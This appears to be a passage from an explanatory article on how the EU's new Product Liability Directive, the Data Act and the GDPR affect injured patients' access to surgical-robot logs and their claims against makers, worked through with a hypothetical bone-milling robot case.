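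### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Most EU countries have no equivalent of US discovery. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, gives people injured by a product some of the same access to evidence. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and expressly includes software. As under the old rules, the patient must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but she doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless.

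If the patient presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it has, provided the order is necessary and proportionate. The court can also require the maker to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which could mean a labelled timeline instead of a file of unexplained numbers.

The directive also requires courts to presume that a product was defective if the maker fails to disclose the evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Once a defect is established, courts must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.

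The court can also presume a defect or causal link because of complexity. If either would be excessively difficult to prove despite the disclosure, the patient only has to show that it is likely. The directive's preamble gives innovative medical devices and machine learning as examples of complexity. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

### A claim over the milling robot

Suppose a hospital buys a new bone-milling robot in March 2027. A year later, as in the milling case, the patient's leg slips while an assistant is blocking the tracking camera, and the cutter goes too deep. A scan confirms the damage, and the surgeon remembers that the robot stopped late. This evidence should make the patient's claim plausible, so she asks the court to order the maker to disclose the log and the design documents.

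| What the maker has | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|
| A complete log, which it discloses | An expert can show that the cutter kept running while the markers were hidden, and the patient can argue that this delay is a defect |
| A log, which it withholds | The court presumes a defect |
| No log, although safety law required one | The court can presume a defect because the robot broke the rule |
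| No log, and no law required one | The patient has to use the scan, the surgeon's testimony and the design documents, perhaps with the presumption for complex cases |

The last row is the most worrying because the maker can't disclose data that the robot never stored. A maker that records very little may be better off than one that records everything and withholds it. The preamble is meant to prevent this by treating the lack of a legally required logging function as a breach of a safety rule. But the AI Act's logging duty won't cover medical devices before August 2028, and probably won't cover a milling robot without AI even then.

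The patient still has to connect the defect to her injury. If the log shows that the cutter kept running while the leg was slipping, a deep cut is the kind of damage one would expect. But if the court has presumed a defect only because the maker withheld the log, it may not know which defect it is presuming, and so can't easily say what damage is typical. The patient could then ask the court to presume the causal link as well, on the grounds that the link is likely but the case is too complex for her to prove it.

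The maker might argue that the assistant shouldn't have leaned in front of the camera. Under the directive, the assistant's action doesn't reduce what the maker owes the patient if the robot was also defective. The maker might be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law.

Mracek would probably have had an easier time proving a defect under these rules, because he could have demanded the maker's data. He might still have lost on causation. A court can presume it in a complex case only if the patient shows that it is likely, and none of Mracek's doctors had said that the robot's failure caused his dysfunction.

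### Robots sold earlier

Which liability rules apply depends on when the particular robot went on the market or into service, not when the injury happened. A patient injured in 2030 by a robot installed in 2025 has to use the old 1985 directive. Lawmakers chose this date so that makers wouldn't face new liability for products they had already sold. The AI Act's exemption for existing models lets a maker keep selling an old model under the old rules, but this one doesn't, because each unit has its own date.

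The old directive also makes the maker liable without proof of carelessness, but it has no general rules on disclosure and none of the new presumptions, so patients have to rely on whatever national law offers. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators that a court can treat a device as defective if it belongs to a group with a potential defect, without proof that the particular device had it. That ruling could help patients if a maker has recalled a series of robots, but not if the only sign of a fault is one patient's injury.

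The new rules can apply to an old robot if someone substantially modifies it after the cut-off, for example with a major software update. A small bug fix wouldn't be enough.

### What the Data Act gives hospitals

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives the user of a connected product a right to the data it generates. For a surgical robot, the user is normally the hospital that owns or leases it. If the maker can readily obtain the data, it must give the data to the hospital free of charge, in a common machine-readable format and with the information needed to interpret it. The hospital can request the data for itself or have the maker send it to someone else, such as an independent engineer, without a lawsuit or a suspected defect.

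Before the hospital signs the contract, the seller has to explain what data the robot can generate, whether it stores the data on the device or on a remote server, and for how long. A hospital could learn at this point that a robot doesn't store pedal signals. For products placed on the market after 12 September 2026, makers also have to build in easy access to the data.

The Data Act doesn't oblige a maker to record any extra data. It covers raw and lightly processed data, such as motor positions, but not conclusions the maker derives from them through substantial further analysis. The patient isn't the user, so she can't invoke the hospital's right to the data, and the hospital may not want to help her if it could be liable itself.

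The patient can instead ask for her personal data under the GDPR. In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that a dental patient was entitled to a free first copy of his records even though he wanted them for a possible claim against the dentist. A robot's log of her operation is arguably her personal data too, since the hospital can link it to her, but the hospital might dispute that motor positions in the log count as personal data.

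### What makers can object to

Makers can object that a log reveals trade secrets. That concern is serious for a planner's source code or a neural network's weights, which a competitor could copy, but much less convincing for a record of when a surgeon lifted her foot off a pedal. Courts can also protect secrets without excluding the evidence. A US judge can restrict documents to the parties' lawyers and experts, and the new EU directive requires that courts have similar powers. Under the Data Act, a maker can insist on confidentiality measures before sharing data, and can refuse to share it only in exceptional cases where serious economic damage is highly likely.

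The confidentiality orders in the TruDi lawsuits may be justified, but they work against other patients' interests by preventing other hospitals from finding out whether the screen was wrong. A judge could reduce this problem by keeping the source code secret and releasing the sequence of events.

Patient privacy is a weak reason to deny a patient the record of her own operation. It is a stronger reason when she wants records from other hospitals to show that the same fault occurred there. But the maker can remove names and dates and supply only the minutes around each fault, since an expert looking for a pattern of robots stopping late doesn't need to identify the patients.

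Makers can also argue that outsiders will misread raw logs. Approval flags and mismatched clocks can indeed easily mislead someone who doesn't know the system. But a maker that interprets the log alone can also make mistakes, and it has an interest in the result. A better safeguard is for the maker to disclose the raw data along with the meaning of each field, the software version and the known clock errors. Experts for the patient and the maker can then analyse the same file, and the court can ask them to explain where they disagree.
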